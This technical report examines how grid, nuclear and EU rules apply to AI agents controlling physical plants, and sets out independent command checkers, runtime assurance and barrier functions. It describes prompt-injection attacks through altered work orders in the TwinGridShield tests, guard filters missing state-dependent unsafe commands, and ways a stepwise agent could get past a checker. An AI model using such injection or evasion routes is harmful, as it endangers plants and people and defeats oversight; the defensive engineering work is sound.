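The companies that run the transmission network and balance supply with demand must staff their real-time positions with certified system operators, who pass an examination and keep their certificates valid through continuing training. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, which an AI agent is not. Likewise, an "operating instruction" is formally defined as a command from operating personnel that changes the state of the grid. Anyone who receives one by voice must normally repeat it back.

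This still allows automatic commands. Grid companies have long used automatic generation control, conventional software that adjusts power plants every few seconds without anyone approving each signal. Certified operators remain responsible for it and can switch it off. A utility could reasonably argue that an agent is the same sort of tool if it adjusts a few plants within narrow limits. The argument is weak if the agent decides which power lines to disconnect across a region, because the operator nominally in charge could no longer judge the decisions before they took effect.

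Even the definition of a control centre refers to human operators. *Aggregation of Control* (Georgoulis, 2026), a presentation for the body that oversees compliance in Texas, gives the definition as one or more facilities hosting operating personnel who monitor and control the grid in real time. A company that replaced those people with software might argue that it no longer had a control centre and was therefore free of the strictest security duties. An auditor would be unlikely to accept this, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

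#### Real-time assessments

Transmission operators must use live data to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, checking both its present state and its state after a possible loss of equipment. If either state exceeds a limit, the operator must carry out a plan to correct it.

Assessing the grid every 30 minutes is reasonable when people make a handful of changes an hour. An agent that changed the flows every minute could make 29 changes between two assessments, and each change would start from a state that nobody had checked. The utility would therefore need to run the single-loss calculation before every command, which is stricter than the standard requires.

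#### Access and change baselines

Whether the security standards apply in full depends largely on whether a computer counts as a critical cyber asset, meaning that its failure or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. An agent that opens breakers clearly meets this definition, while a model that forecasts next week's demand normally doesn't. Many utilities can therefore use AI for planning with few formalities, but letting the same software send commands to grid equipment would immediately change which rules apply to it.

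For control centres and other important sites, the standards then require background checks and training for people with access, a defined electronic perimeter around the systems, and controlled remote access through it. A language model hosted by an outside vendor fits these requirements badly because its weights sit on shared machines that the utility can't inspect, and the people who maintain it don't work for the utility. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a set of slides by a NERC manager, reported in July 2026 that NERC had raised its project on third-party cloud services from medium to high priority. The drafting team was still taking informal comments in August.

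Utilities also keep a baseline for each critical system that records its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and check that it hasn't weakened security. Replacing an AI model with a retrained one could count as such a change, but an edited instruction or a new reference document might never appear in the baseline's list of software versions.

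FERC approved a revision of these rules in March 2026. The order, FERC (2026), covers 11 security standards and lets utilities use virtual machines, which are software copies of computers that can move between servers. NERC explained that the new versions extend change management beyond fixed baselines because virtual machines have no permanent hardware. The new versions become mandatory 24 months after the order took effect, rounded up to the start of a quarter, which is 1 July 2028. A utility can adopt them earlier by notifying its regional body.

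The revision also lets a utility skip a required action if it can demonstrate that the system is incapable of it. The utility then chooses an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, but someone will probably try to use the exception for a neural network. FERC worried that utilities had no duty to report using the exception, so it ordered NERC to write criteria, require a report of each use and give the Commission anonymised totals every year. FERC did not require advance approval, so the utility will still be the first to judge whether the exception applies.

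#### Penalties

NERC and its regional bodies enforce the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also act alone. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, so an agent that broke one requirement every day of a 30-day trial could in theory cost its owner over $45 million. Actual penalties are far smaller. In 2019, in one of the largest security cases, NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations. The risk of a fine still discourages companies from running an agent to find out whether it complies.

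### What NERC and FERC did in 2026

NERC's main action on AI in 2026 concerned the electricity that AI consumes. In May it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest grade, on "computational loads", meaning data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites. NERC (2026) says that these loads could grow exponentially within four years and that the industry needs to act at once on modelling, commissioning and protection. Regional body ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists seven actions, which it says are needed because large customers' loads had dropped off or oscillated within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

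Utilities can't yet predict much of this behaviour. SAN reports that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW (77%) of the 33,282 MW of data centre load that NERC evaluated would respond to a disturbance. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) notes that a separate guideline on large loads, also from May, is voluntary. PJM operates a grid covering 13 states, and its *Compliance Update* (2026) sets out draft definitions that would add the owners and operators of computational load sites to NERC's rules of procedure. Those owners and operators could then have duties because of the power their data centres draw, but the rules would still not define an agent that runs inside a data centre and dispatches power plants.

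NERC has written much less about AI as a controller. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as support for operators and creates no requirements. Its roadmap for the security standards, released in January 2026, included AI in its scope. In an 88-response survey for the roadmap, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, behind supply chains, ransomware and drones. None of the changes to standards that Buchanan lists is specific to AI. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, acknowledged in remarks published by the American Public Power Association that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards.

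The low ranking may not reflect how agents would arrive, though it is understandable while few utilities give AI any control. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that the grid depends increasingly on "low impact" systems, which include smaller wind, solar and battery sites and have lighter security duties. If one vendor's agent ran 50 such sites of 40 MW each, one faulty update could disconnect all 2,000 MW at once, as much as the large power plant in the frequency example. The N-1 criterion traditionally counts pieces of equipment, so for agents, grid planners would also have to count everything that depends on the same software as a single element.

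### When the EU's AI Act covers grid software

European operators follow the same single-loss rule under a 2017 EU regulation on running transmission systems. Separately, grid software that counts as a safety component under Annex III of the AI Act will be subject to the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027.

A model that chooses which districts to disconnect when the grid frequency collapses would almost certainly count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it performs a safety function. A demand forecast or a tool that summarises maintenance notes normally would not. The Act also exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a person to assess, but the provider must document that conclusion.

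It is unclear whether an agent that shifts output between power plants is a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and the agent's failure could overload lines and black out a hospital. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure directly and that it doesn't need in order to function. On that reading, a backup monitor would be a safety component, but an agent that has become essential to dispatch might not be. A cautious provider would rely on the definition, because a recital can help to interpret a provision but can't override it.

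High-risk status would be less of a barrier here than the label suggests. Providers assess the conformity of these systems themselves, without a notified body, and register them with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. Grid companies are exempt from the fundamental-rights assessment the Act requires of some other users.

### What AI does in control rooms now

Most AI in control rooms forecasts, summarises or recommends, and people act on the result.

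| Use | Example | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and solar | The Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine-learning forecasts in a 2025 paper | Operators and conventional dispatch software |
| Outage paperwork | California's grid operator prepared a 2025 pilot of generative AI that reads outage reports | Engineers who previously searched the reports by hand |
| Real-time advice | ERCOT's paper also covers recommendations to operators during critical moments | Operators |
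| Trading and running batteries | Commercial software bids batteries into electricity markets and charges or discharges them | The software, within the market's dispatch instructions |

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents AI advice as a way to make better-informed and faster decisions, but its list of applications is weak evidence of how well they work. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), based on PJM's own trials, is cautious. It describes the technology's potential as enormous but not something that will be realised overnight, and sets out five needs the company would have to meet first. A working group run from 2022 to 2024 by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, saw a role for AI in easing operators' data overload and mental workload.

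Battery software comes closest to closed-loop control, in which a learned model's output goes to equipment without a person in between. It works because a battery has firm physical limits and the grid operator's own software still checks the whole system. For switching and dispatch on the transmission network, the strongest results come from simulation. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents keep a simulated network running through line losses and changing demand. Good agents kept it running for long periods, but a simulated blackout has no real consequences, and the agents faced only the faults that the organisers had modelled.

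Utilities report more interest in AI than use of it. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, a commentary by a manager at the contractor Actalent, cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives. Some 96% called AI a strategic focus, while 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages. The commentary recommends testing tools on a digital twin with no connection to the grid and leaving the final decision to a person. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Dependency matters even when AI only gives advice, because operators who seldom work without a tool may respond slowly when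 it fails.

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant does have a safe state, but reaching it requires stopping the reaction and then cooling the fuel for a long time, because the fuel still gives off roughly 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown. Regulators therefore approve a detailed safety analysis before a plant operates, and the owner has to check later changes against it.

#### Changes that need the regulator's approval

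In the United States the test is in 10 CFR 50.59, a regulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An owner may alter the plant or its procedures without asking first if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) and meets none of eight criteria. The owner needs prior approval if the change would:

- increase the frequency of an analysed accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either, by more than a minimal amount (four criteria);
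- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those analysed (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the calculation method used in the safety analysis.

The regulation requires the same evaluation for tests and experiments, which include running equipment outside its design bounds or in a way inconsistent with the safety analysis. An agent that explored unfamiliar settings would immediately trigger this requirement.

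Suppose an owner wants an agent to adjust the pumps and valves that feed water to four steam generators. Ordinary control equipment does this job, but the safety analysis includes loss of feedwater as an accident. Industry guidance accepted by the NRC treats an increase of up to 10% in an accident's frequency as minimal. If loss of feedwater is expected once in ten years, the agent may therefore add no more than one event in 100 years. Showing that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of operation without a failure. The roughly 94 US reactors together could accumulate that much in a little over three years, but only if they all ran the same agent on comparable equipment.

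The criterion on different results is probably harder still to meet. If four separate controllers each serve one steam generator, the analysis may assume that a fault affects only one generator. A single agent controlling the water to all four generators could cut it off to all of them at the same time. Engineers faced this problem when plants first replaced analogue controllers with shared digital ones. The usual remedies, such as separate devices or independent limits on each valve, would also help with an agent.

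Even if the change were approved, the agent would not be in charge of the reactor, because another NRC rule allows only licensed operators to handle the controls that directly affect the nuclear reaction or power level. Equipment that affects them indirectly, which could include the feedwater system, may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Conventional automatic controllers comply with this rule because the plant's safety analysis already describes them.

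These rules may change, since an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months.

Britain and Canada both limit regulatory approval to certain changes at nuclear plants, but they use different criteria. A British site licence requires the operator to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety, and to grade each by its safety significance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its agreement before the more serious ones proceed. In Canada, approval depends on the licensing basis, the set of documents and commitments on which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) granted the licence. Operators notify the CNSC of changes within the licensing basis and need approval for changes outside it.

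#### What the regulators say about AI

None of the three countries has a separate licensing rule for AI in nuclear plants. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts uses by autonomy, from software that gives a person insight to fully autonomous operation, and the NRC expects to scrutinise uses more closely as autonomy increases. ONR and England's Environment Agency worked through trial applications in a regulatory "sandbox", where regulators and developers discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission.

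In September 2024 the NRC, ONR and CNSC published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed, and to design the surrounding system so that a failure stays manageable. They also note that existing nuclear standards may not fully suit AI. Under this advice, the feedwater agent is better with independent limits on each valve, but the principles don't specify how much evidence either version would need.

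Nuclear plants have so far started using AI where failure matters least. In 2024, the operator of Diablo Canyon in California announced that the plant would use generative AI to search its technical documents. The AI doesn't control the plant's equipment in this role, but a wrong answer could still mislead an engineer who relied on it for a repair.

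## Limiting the commands an agent can give

The rules for plants, products and grids all leave some room for an agent whose commands must pass through independent software that can block them. The operator can then base its safety argument on that software, a small conventional program, instead of on a learned model.

This design has four parts at the reactor. The agent proposes a setpoint, such as 68 °C. The command checker, which runs on its own computer, accepts or rejects the proposal. The fallback controller is the existing PLC program, which holds the vessel at 65 °C and can open the cooling valve fully. The safety instrumented system keeps its own probe and its 85 °C limit, and neither the agent nor the checker can write to it.

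The agent has no permission to write to the PLC, so its proposals go to the checker. The checker reads the vessel's condition, applies its tests and either forwards the setpoint or rejects it. After a rejection, the PLC keeps the last accepted setpoint and the agent may try again. The fallback takes over if the agent stops responding, the checker rejects several proposals in a row, or the temperature reaches a switching point for any reason.

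### From Simplex to runtime assurance

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems and to update control software while the software was running. An operator who wants to try an agent on a live reactor has much the same problem.

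Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the underlying idea in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if verified software prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

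Control is harder because nobody can check a command the way they can check a sorted list. A setpoint of 68 °C may be better or worse than 67 °C, and the staff will find out only when the batch is finished. Sha therefore has the checker reject any command that might take the plant outside the range that the simple controller can stabilise. The checker allows all other commands, even if they look odd.

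Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. It has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one derived from the older 747, whose control laws engineers understood well because they had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

A majority vote among three copies of an agent would not give the same protection, because copies of a learned model share its mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives such shared faults as the reason for pairing a complex controller with a different, simpler one. The simple controller can do much less than the complex one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. The reactor's fallback only has to keep the vessel under control, and it can't raise the yield or trade speed for purity.

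The broader term runtime assurance covers any mechanism that checks a controller's output during operation and changes it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software for avoiding ground collisions rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without any information about why the jet was diving.

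Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying such a mechanism again, because the mechanism doesn't depend on how that controller works. For the reactor, this would largely remove the need for a full safety review of each retrained model, provided the safety argument relies only on the checker and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. An agent that kept reaching its limits would put the fallback in charge for much of the day, and the company would gain little from the agent.

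### When the fallback has to take over

A plant can be inside all its limits and already beyond recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop. The reactor at 84 °C and climbing is in the same position with respect to its trip. The fallback therefore has to act earlier, at a temperature that depends on how fast the vessel can heat up and how long cooling takes to work:

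latest switching point = trip temperature − fastest rise × delay

The figures that follow are illustrative. At 85 °C the reaction releases 200 kW, enough to warm the contents by 2 °C a minute if no heat were removed. The delay is 3.5 minutes: half a minute for the probe to register a change and the checker to run, one minute for the valve to open, and two minutes for cold water to fill the jacket and cool the steel.

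85 °C − 2 °C per minute × 3.5 minutes = 78 °C

At 78 °C the reaction releases about 123 kW and the jacket can remove 265 kW, so the temperature will fall once the cooling takes effect.

The 2 °C a minute must be the fastest rise anywhere below the trip, because the reaction speeds up as it warms. If it were only the rate at 78 °C, the vessel would be at almost 88 °C after 3.5 minutes. Measurement errors also reduce the margin. A probe that may read 1 °C low moves the switching point down to 77 °C, and readings that may also be a minute old move it further, to 75 °C.

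In practice the company would set the fallback to act much sooner, perhaps at 72 °C, because the approved range for the medicine ends at 70 °C. The calculation gives the highest setting at which the fallback could still prevent a trip, and it applies only to this vessel. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that the rule is only as good as their knowledge of the conditions from which the fallback can recover.

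The design also has to specify when the agent gets control back. If this happened as soon as the temperature fell below the switching point, an agent still calling for more heat would push the temperature up again, and control of the valve would switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out equipment. A latched design avoids it by keeping the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met. At the reactor, the condition could be that the batch has ended and an operator has reviewed what happened.

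### Fixed ranges and rate limits

The simplest check compares each setpoint the agent proposes with fixed limits. It might accept setpoints between 60 and 70 °C and changes of no more than 1 °C in 30 minutes. It needs to store only the setpoints accepted in the past half hour, and an engineer can test every boundary in an afternoon. It would reject a request for 78 °C, a value with a misplaced decimal point, or a pressure value sent to the temperature setpoint by mistake.

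Refusing the 78 °C command is better here than clamping it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value, 70 °C. An agent that sends 78 °C has probably misread something, and there is no reason to think that 70 °C suits the batch.

Fixed limits take no account of what is in the vessel, so they would miss a build-up of raw material at 60 °C.

### Rules that depend on the state of the plant

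The checker can catch such a build-up by applying the earlier formula for the highest temperature the contents could reach without cooling:

accept only if setpoint + unreacted share × 60 °C ≤ 85 °C

A setpoint of 68 °C gives 74 °C and passes when 10% of the charge is unreacted, but gives 92 °C and fails when 40% is unreacted. The command is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from its text whether it is safe.

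Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested how language models handle such commands. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states, and the command was safe in only one of them. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a light curtain (a set of beams that detects people) is clear, but not when it is blocked. A model earned credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

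| Model | Correct pairs, command only | With the safety rules added | With the rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the machine state, the model receives exactly the same input for both halves of a pair, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't reliably get both right. The three successes in the first two columns came from random variation between calls. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't show this problem. Given only the commands, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small refused everything, yet Mistral Small got almost twice as many cases right (33 of 50 against 17) because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

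The last column is weak evidence about current AI because the models are small, the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, and the state data were complete and correct. A stronger model might well score 15. But the argument about missing information holds for any model, and it also applies to filters that screen text for harmful content. The filter Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on machine state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

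A short conventional program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right. It was bound to, because the same rules had defined the correct answers, but the result shows why the checker should be conventional software wherever engineers can write the rule down. Even with the permitted ranges in its prompt, Mistral 7B failed to refuse 3 of 35 out-of-range commands. A simple range check in ordinary code would have caught all three.

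The checker has to get the plant's state from validated sources, not from the command. If an agent writes "only 10% of the charge is unreacted", the checker should ignore the claim and use its own measurement. It also has to allow for the plant changing between the check and the command's execution. At the reactor, it could read the sensors immediately before forwarding a setpoint and discard any approval older than a few seconds.

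### Prediction with a plant model

A checker with a model of the plant can calculate where a command would lead. Hobbs and colleagues describe a checker that predicts the plant's state just after the proposed command, then simulates the fallback taking over from that state. It accepts the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a vessel at 65 °C with spare cooling capacity. The fallback can be a complex planner, because the plant can always follow the last plan that passed the check.

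A model that accounted for the reaction being slower at 78 °C than at 85 °C would let the reactor switch to its fallback as late as about 79.3 °C, but the extra 1.3 degrees are not worth the risk. If the real reaction released 20% more heat than the model assumed, a vessel left until 79.3 °C would reach the trip at 85 °C after 2.9 minutes, before the cooling took effect. With the simpler limit of 78 °C, the vessel would take about 3.7 minutes to reach 85 °C, so the fallback would still be in time.

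*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a checker of this kind for language-model agents that send commands to a power grid. The agent can only change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. The checker applies each proposed command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting flows with a simplified method that leaves out voltage. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the disconnected load stays within a set limit. Otherwise it blocks the command and sends a person or a separately certified controller a list of the limits the command would have broken.

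The test ran 1,000 trials on a standard 14-node network with 20 lines. Half simulated attacks in which someone had planted instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a work order altered to include a command to open a heavily loaded line. A random generator stood in for the agent instead of a language model. Rafy set it to propose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, and it proposed 421 such commands in the 500 attacked trials.

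| Method | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was correctly written. The text filter caught only the attacks that used obvious wording.

Rafy acknowledges that the same model decided which commands were unsafe and then checked them, so the zero result shows only that the program does what its rules say. In a more informative second experiment, Rafy left the checker's model unchanged but altered the simulated grid, so that the two no longer matched. The table shows the share of unsafe commands the checker then accepted.

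| Size of the error | Loads differ from the measurements by up to this much | Real line ratings are lower than the model's by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the load measurements partly cancel out, but ratings that are all too high bias every decision toward approval. An operator can compensate with a margin. If the checker had used ratings 20% lower than those in its model, it would have caught the overloads in the bottom right cell, but it would also have refused some safe commands. TwinGridShield also checks only the grid that the command would produce, so it doesn't apply the single-loss rule. A real control room would need a checker that did.

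### Control barrier functions

The checks so far either accept or refuse a command. A control barrier function can adjust it by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe. Engineers first choose a quantity h that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the boundary. For the reactor, h could be the distance to the switching point, 78 °C minus the current temperature. The filter then enforces

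rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. In words, the plant may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must move, and at the boundary it may not move any closer. For the reactor, the condition becomes

temperature rise per minute ≤ α × (78 °C − temperature)

With α set to 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by up to 1 °C a minute at 68 °C, by up to 0.4 °C a minute at 74 °C, and not at all at 78 °C. At 74 °C the reaction releases about 93 kW, enough to warm the vessel by 0.93 °C a minute without cooling. The jacket therefore has to remove at least 53 kW to keep the rise to 0.4 °C a minute. If the main controller's command is for 30 kW of cooling, the filter raises it to 53 kW. If the command is for 80 kW, the filter leaves it unchanged. Each time, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands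 that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the controller's.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment can satisfy the inequality from every state inside the boundary. Here it can, because the jacket can remove 265 kW at 78 °C, where the inequality requires only 123 kW. The formula ignores the 3.5-minute delay, so the 7-degree margin between 78 °C and the trip temperature must be large enough to absorb the temperature rise during that delay.

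Hobbs and colleagues favour such filters because they intervene gradually, without the abrupt switching of Simplex. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chatter among the drawbacks of safety filters and presents Simplex as the better choice for real-time systems with little computing power.

| Check | Information it needs | What it catches at the reactor | What it misses |
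|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range and rate limit | Recently accepted setpoints | A request for 78 °C | Raw material building up at 60 °C |
| Rule based on plant state | Trustworthy readings | Warming a vessel with 40% of the charge unreacted | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Prediction with a model | Readings and an accurate model | Commands whose effects appear minutes later | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong |
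| Control barrier function | Readings, a model and a proven safe region | Approaching the limit too fast | The same, and cases where the equipment is too weak to respond |

The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest, assuming their information is correct. A stronger check needs more information, so it can fail in more ways, which is a reason to keep the fixed limits in place underneath it. Fixed limits, the rule on unreacted material and the switching point are probably enough for the medicine reactor. A barrier function would have to act on the cooling valve, which means changing a proven control loop. Barrier functions are better suited to faster machines such as vehicles and walking robots.

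### Building the checker

Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the checker or the simple controller. The simple parts must always run on time, and they must keep working despite every fault the design allows for. At the reactor, this means an agent sending a thousand proposals a second must not delay the next temperature check. If the checker stops, the PLC must detect the missing signal and return to its own setpoint.

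How well the company must build the checker depends on how much it relies on the checker in its risk calculation. Ordinary control software could cut the exploring agent's overheatings only from ten a year to one, which is still too many. If the company instead builds the checker to the safety standard, with a dangerous fault about once in 100 years (roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour), each fault lets through about one overheating before staff notice, as with the trip. This adds 0.01 overheatings a year to the 0.1 from ordinary control failures, which puts the risk of a rupture about 10% above the company's target. A slightly better trip would make up the difference.

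False alarms also matter. In a study of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions in their requirements, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance. Operators would similarly resist a fallback that took over the reactor three times a week. They should be able to switch off the agent at any time, but switching off the checker must also switch off the agent.

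### Where the guarantee ends

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside its encoded limits, but only if three conditions hold: every command passes through the checker, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts the result exactly. The first two conditions depend on access control, but no model predicts a real plant's behaviour exactly.

Any check depends on correct readings. A stuck probe would mislead both the checker and the fallback if they relied on it alone, so they need a second one. They should also test whether readings are recent and plausible, since a temperature that stays constant to a tenth of a degree for an hour is suspicious. The F-16 system does nothing when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on false data could fly the jet into the ground. The reactor can do the opposite and start full cooling,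 which does little harm if the alarm was false, as long as the fallback also closes the feed so that raw material doesn't build up in a cold vessel.

The plant can also change after engineers design the fallback. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may alter a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Suppose deposits in the jacket halve its cooling. The temperature above which the reaction outruns full cooling then drops from 93 °C to about 79 °C. A fallback that acted at 78 °C would be too late, because the vessel would reach 83 °C before the cooling took effect. The trip relies on the same jacket, so it could close the feed but not cool the material already in the vessel. Staff would have to measure the jacket's cooling regularly and disconnect the agent if the cooling fell below the value used in the calculation.

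A checker enforces only the limits built into it. One that tested only for overheating would approve 70 °C for 11 hours, which in the earlier example left too much impurity in the medicine. TwinGridShield does not account for voltage, cascading failures or the possibility that its map of the network is out of date.

Finally, a series of acceptable commands can lead to a state with no safe way out. Suppose the agent holds the reactor at 60 °C while unreacted material builds up to 40% of the charge. The rule on unreacted material still accepts this, since 60 + 24 = 84 °C. But if the agent then fails, the fallback returns the vessel to 65 °C, which is no longer safe because a loss of cooling could take it to 89 °C. This breaks the property that Hobbs and colleagues call viability, which requires that no accepted action remove the safe options that come after it. The company could restore viability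 by closing the feed at the one-third limit for 65 °C even when the vessel is colder. Rafy tested only single commands, so his results don't show how his checker would handle an agent that moved towards an unsafe state in steps.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

All these designs assume that the fallback can reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop, while a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear air. The reactor falls between these two cases, since its safe state needs cooling water and a working stirrer.

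A walking robot is an extreme case, because cutting its power makes it fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied the problem at Siemens with a humanoid robot that moves small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain and an emergency stop button are connected to a safety PLC, which sends the robot a radio command to stand still. On a conventional machine, the PLC would open two switches to cut the power. In a Siemens reference design, such a pair of switches fails dangerously about once in 79,000 years. The humanoid relies on its balancing software to stop, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. The researchers therefore claim no safety grade for the complete system.

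Stopping also takes longer. The estimated worst case is about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, including 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the robot's own movement. The total would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the radio link used its full timeout of 192 milliseconds. The machinery standard applied assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could cover about 1.8 to 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell. Stopping more sharply wouldn't solve this, because the robot can fall if it halts too abruptly, and if one foot is in the air it has to finish the step first.

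In 12 tests, the researchers cut the communication link, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in five (at 95% confidence).

Grids have the same problem. When TwinGridShield refuses a command, it leaves the grid as it is, which is safe only if the grid was already secure. If a line is overloaded and the agent's remedy is unsafe, refusing the remedy leaves the line overloaded. A person or other software must then have a corrective plan ready and enough time to carry it out before the line trips.

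## Identity, permissions, records and shutdown

A command checker can protect a reactor only if every command has to pass through it. On many plant networks nothing ensures this, because the equipment doesn't verify who is sending a command. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that many PLCs still use, has no way to identify the sender, so a PLC that accepts Modbus commands over a network will change its temperature setpoint for any computer that can connect to it. Sharif (2026) notes in *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* that two newer protocols, DNP3 and OPC UA, can authenticate messages, but that plants rarely use this feature in DNP3 and often disable it in OPC UA for speed. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks run without authentication or encryption.

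An agent makes this gap more serious. If the reactor's setpoint changes to 69 °C, staff need to know whether the agent, an operator or an intruder changed it, and be able to cut off that sender without stopping the plant. Trust infrastructure meets these needs with verifiable identities, permissions, records and a means of shutdown, but it can't determine whether 69 °C is a good temperature.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in plants

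In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published the main government guidance on connecting AI to plants. It has four principles. The first is that operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, including in the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. The second is that they should check whether AI suits the task better than an established tool, and control what happens to the plant's data. The third is governance, with clear responsibilities, audits, and tests on separate equipment before the AI goes into production. The fourth is oversight and failsafe measures, so that people can follow what the AI does and the plant can run without it.

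In a table of risks, the agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and language models can produce plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision, but they use "safety" to mean functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people or property. On that reading, the advice clearly rules out letting a language model decide when to trip the reactor. Choosing 67 °C over 66 °C is arguably not a safety decision if a separate checker and trip enforce the limits. It becomes one if the company's risk calculation relies on the model choosing sensibly.

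The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network. This works well for a model that forecasts maintenance or recommends a setpoint for an operator to enter, but an agent that sends its own setpoints also needs an inbound path. A company could send the reactor's readings out through a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and use a separate path that accepts only setpoint proposals in a fixed format. The agent then couldn't explore the network or log in to the PLC, even if an attacker had planted instructions in its documents.

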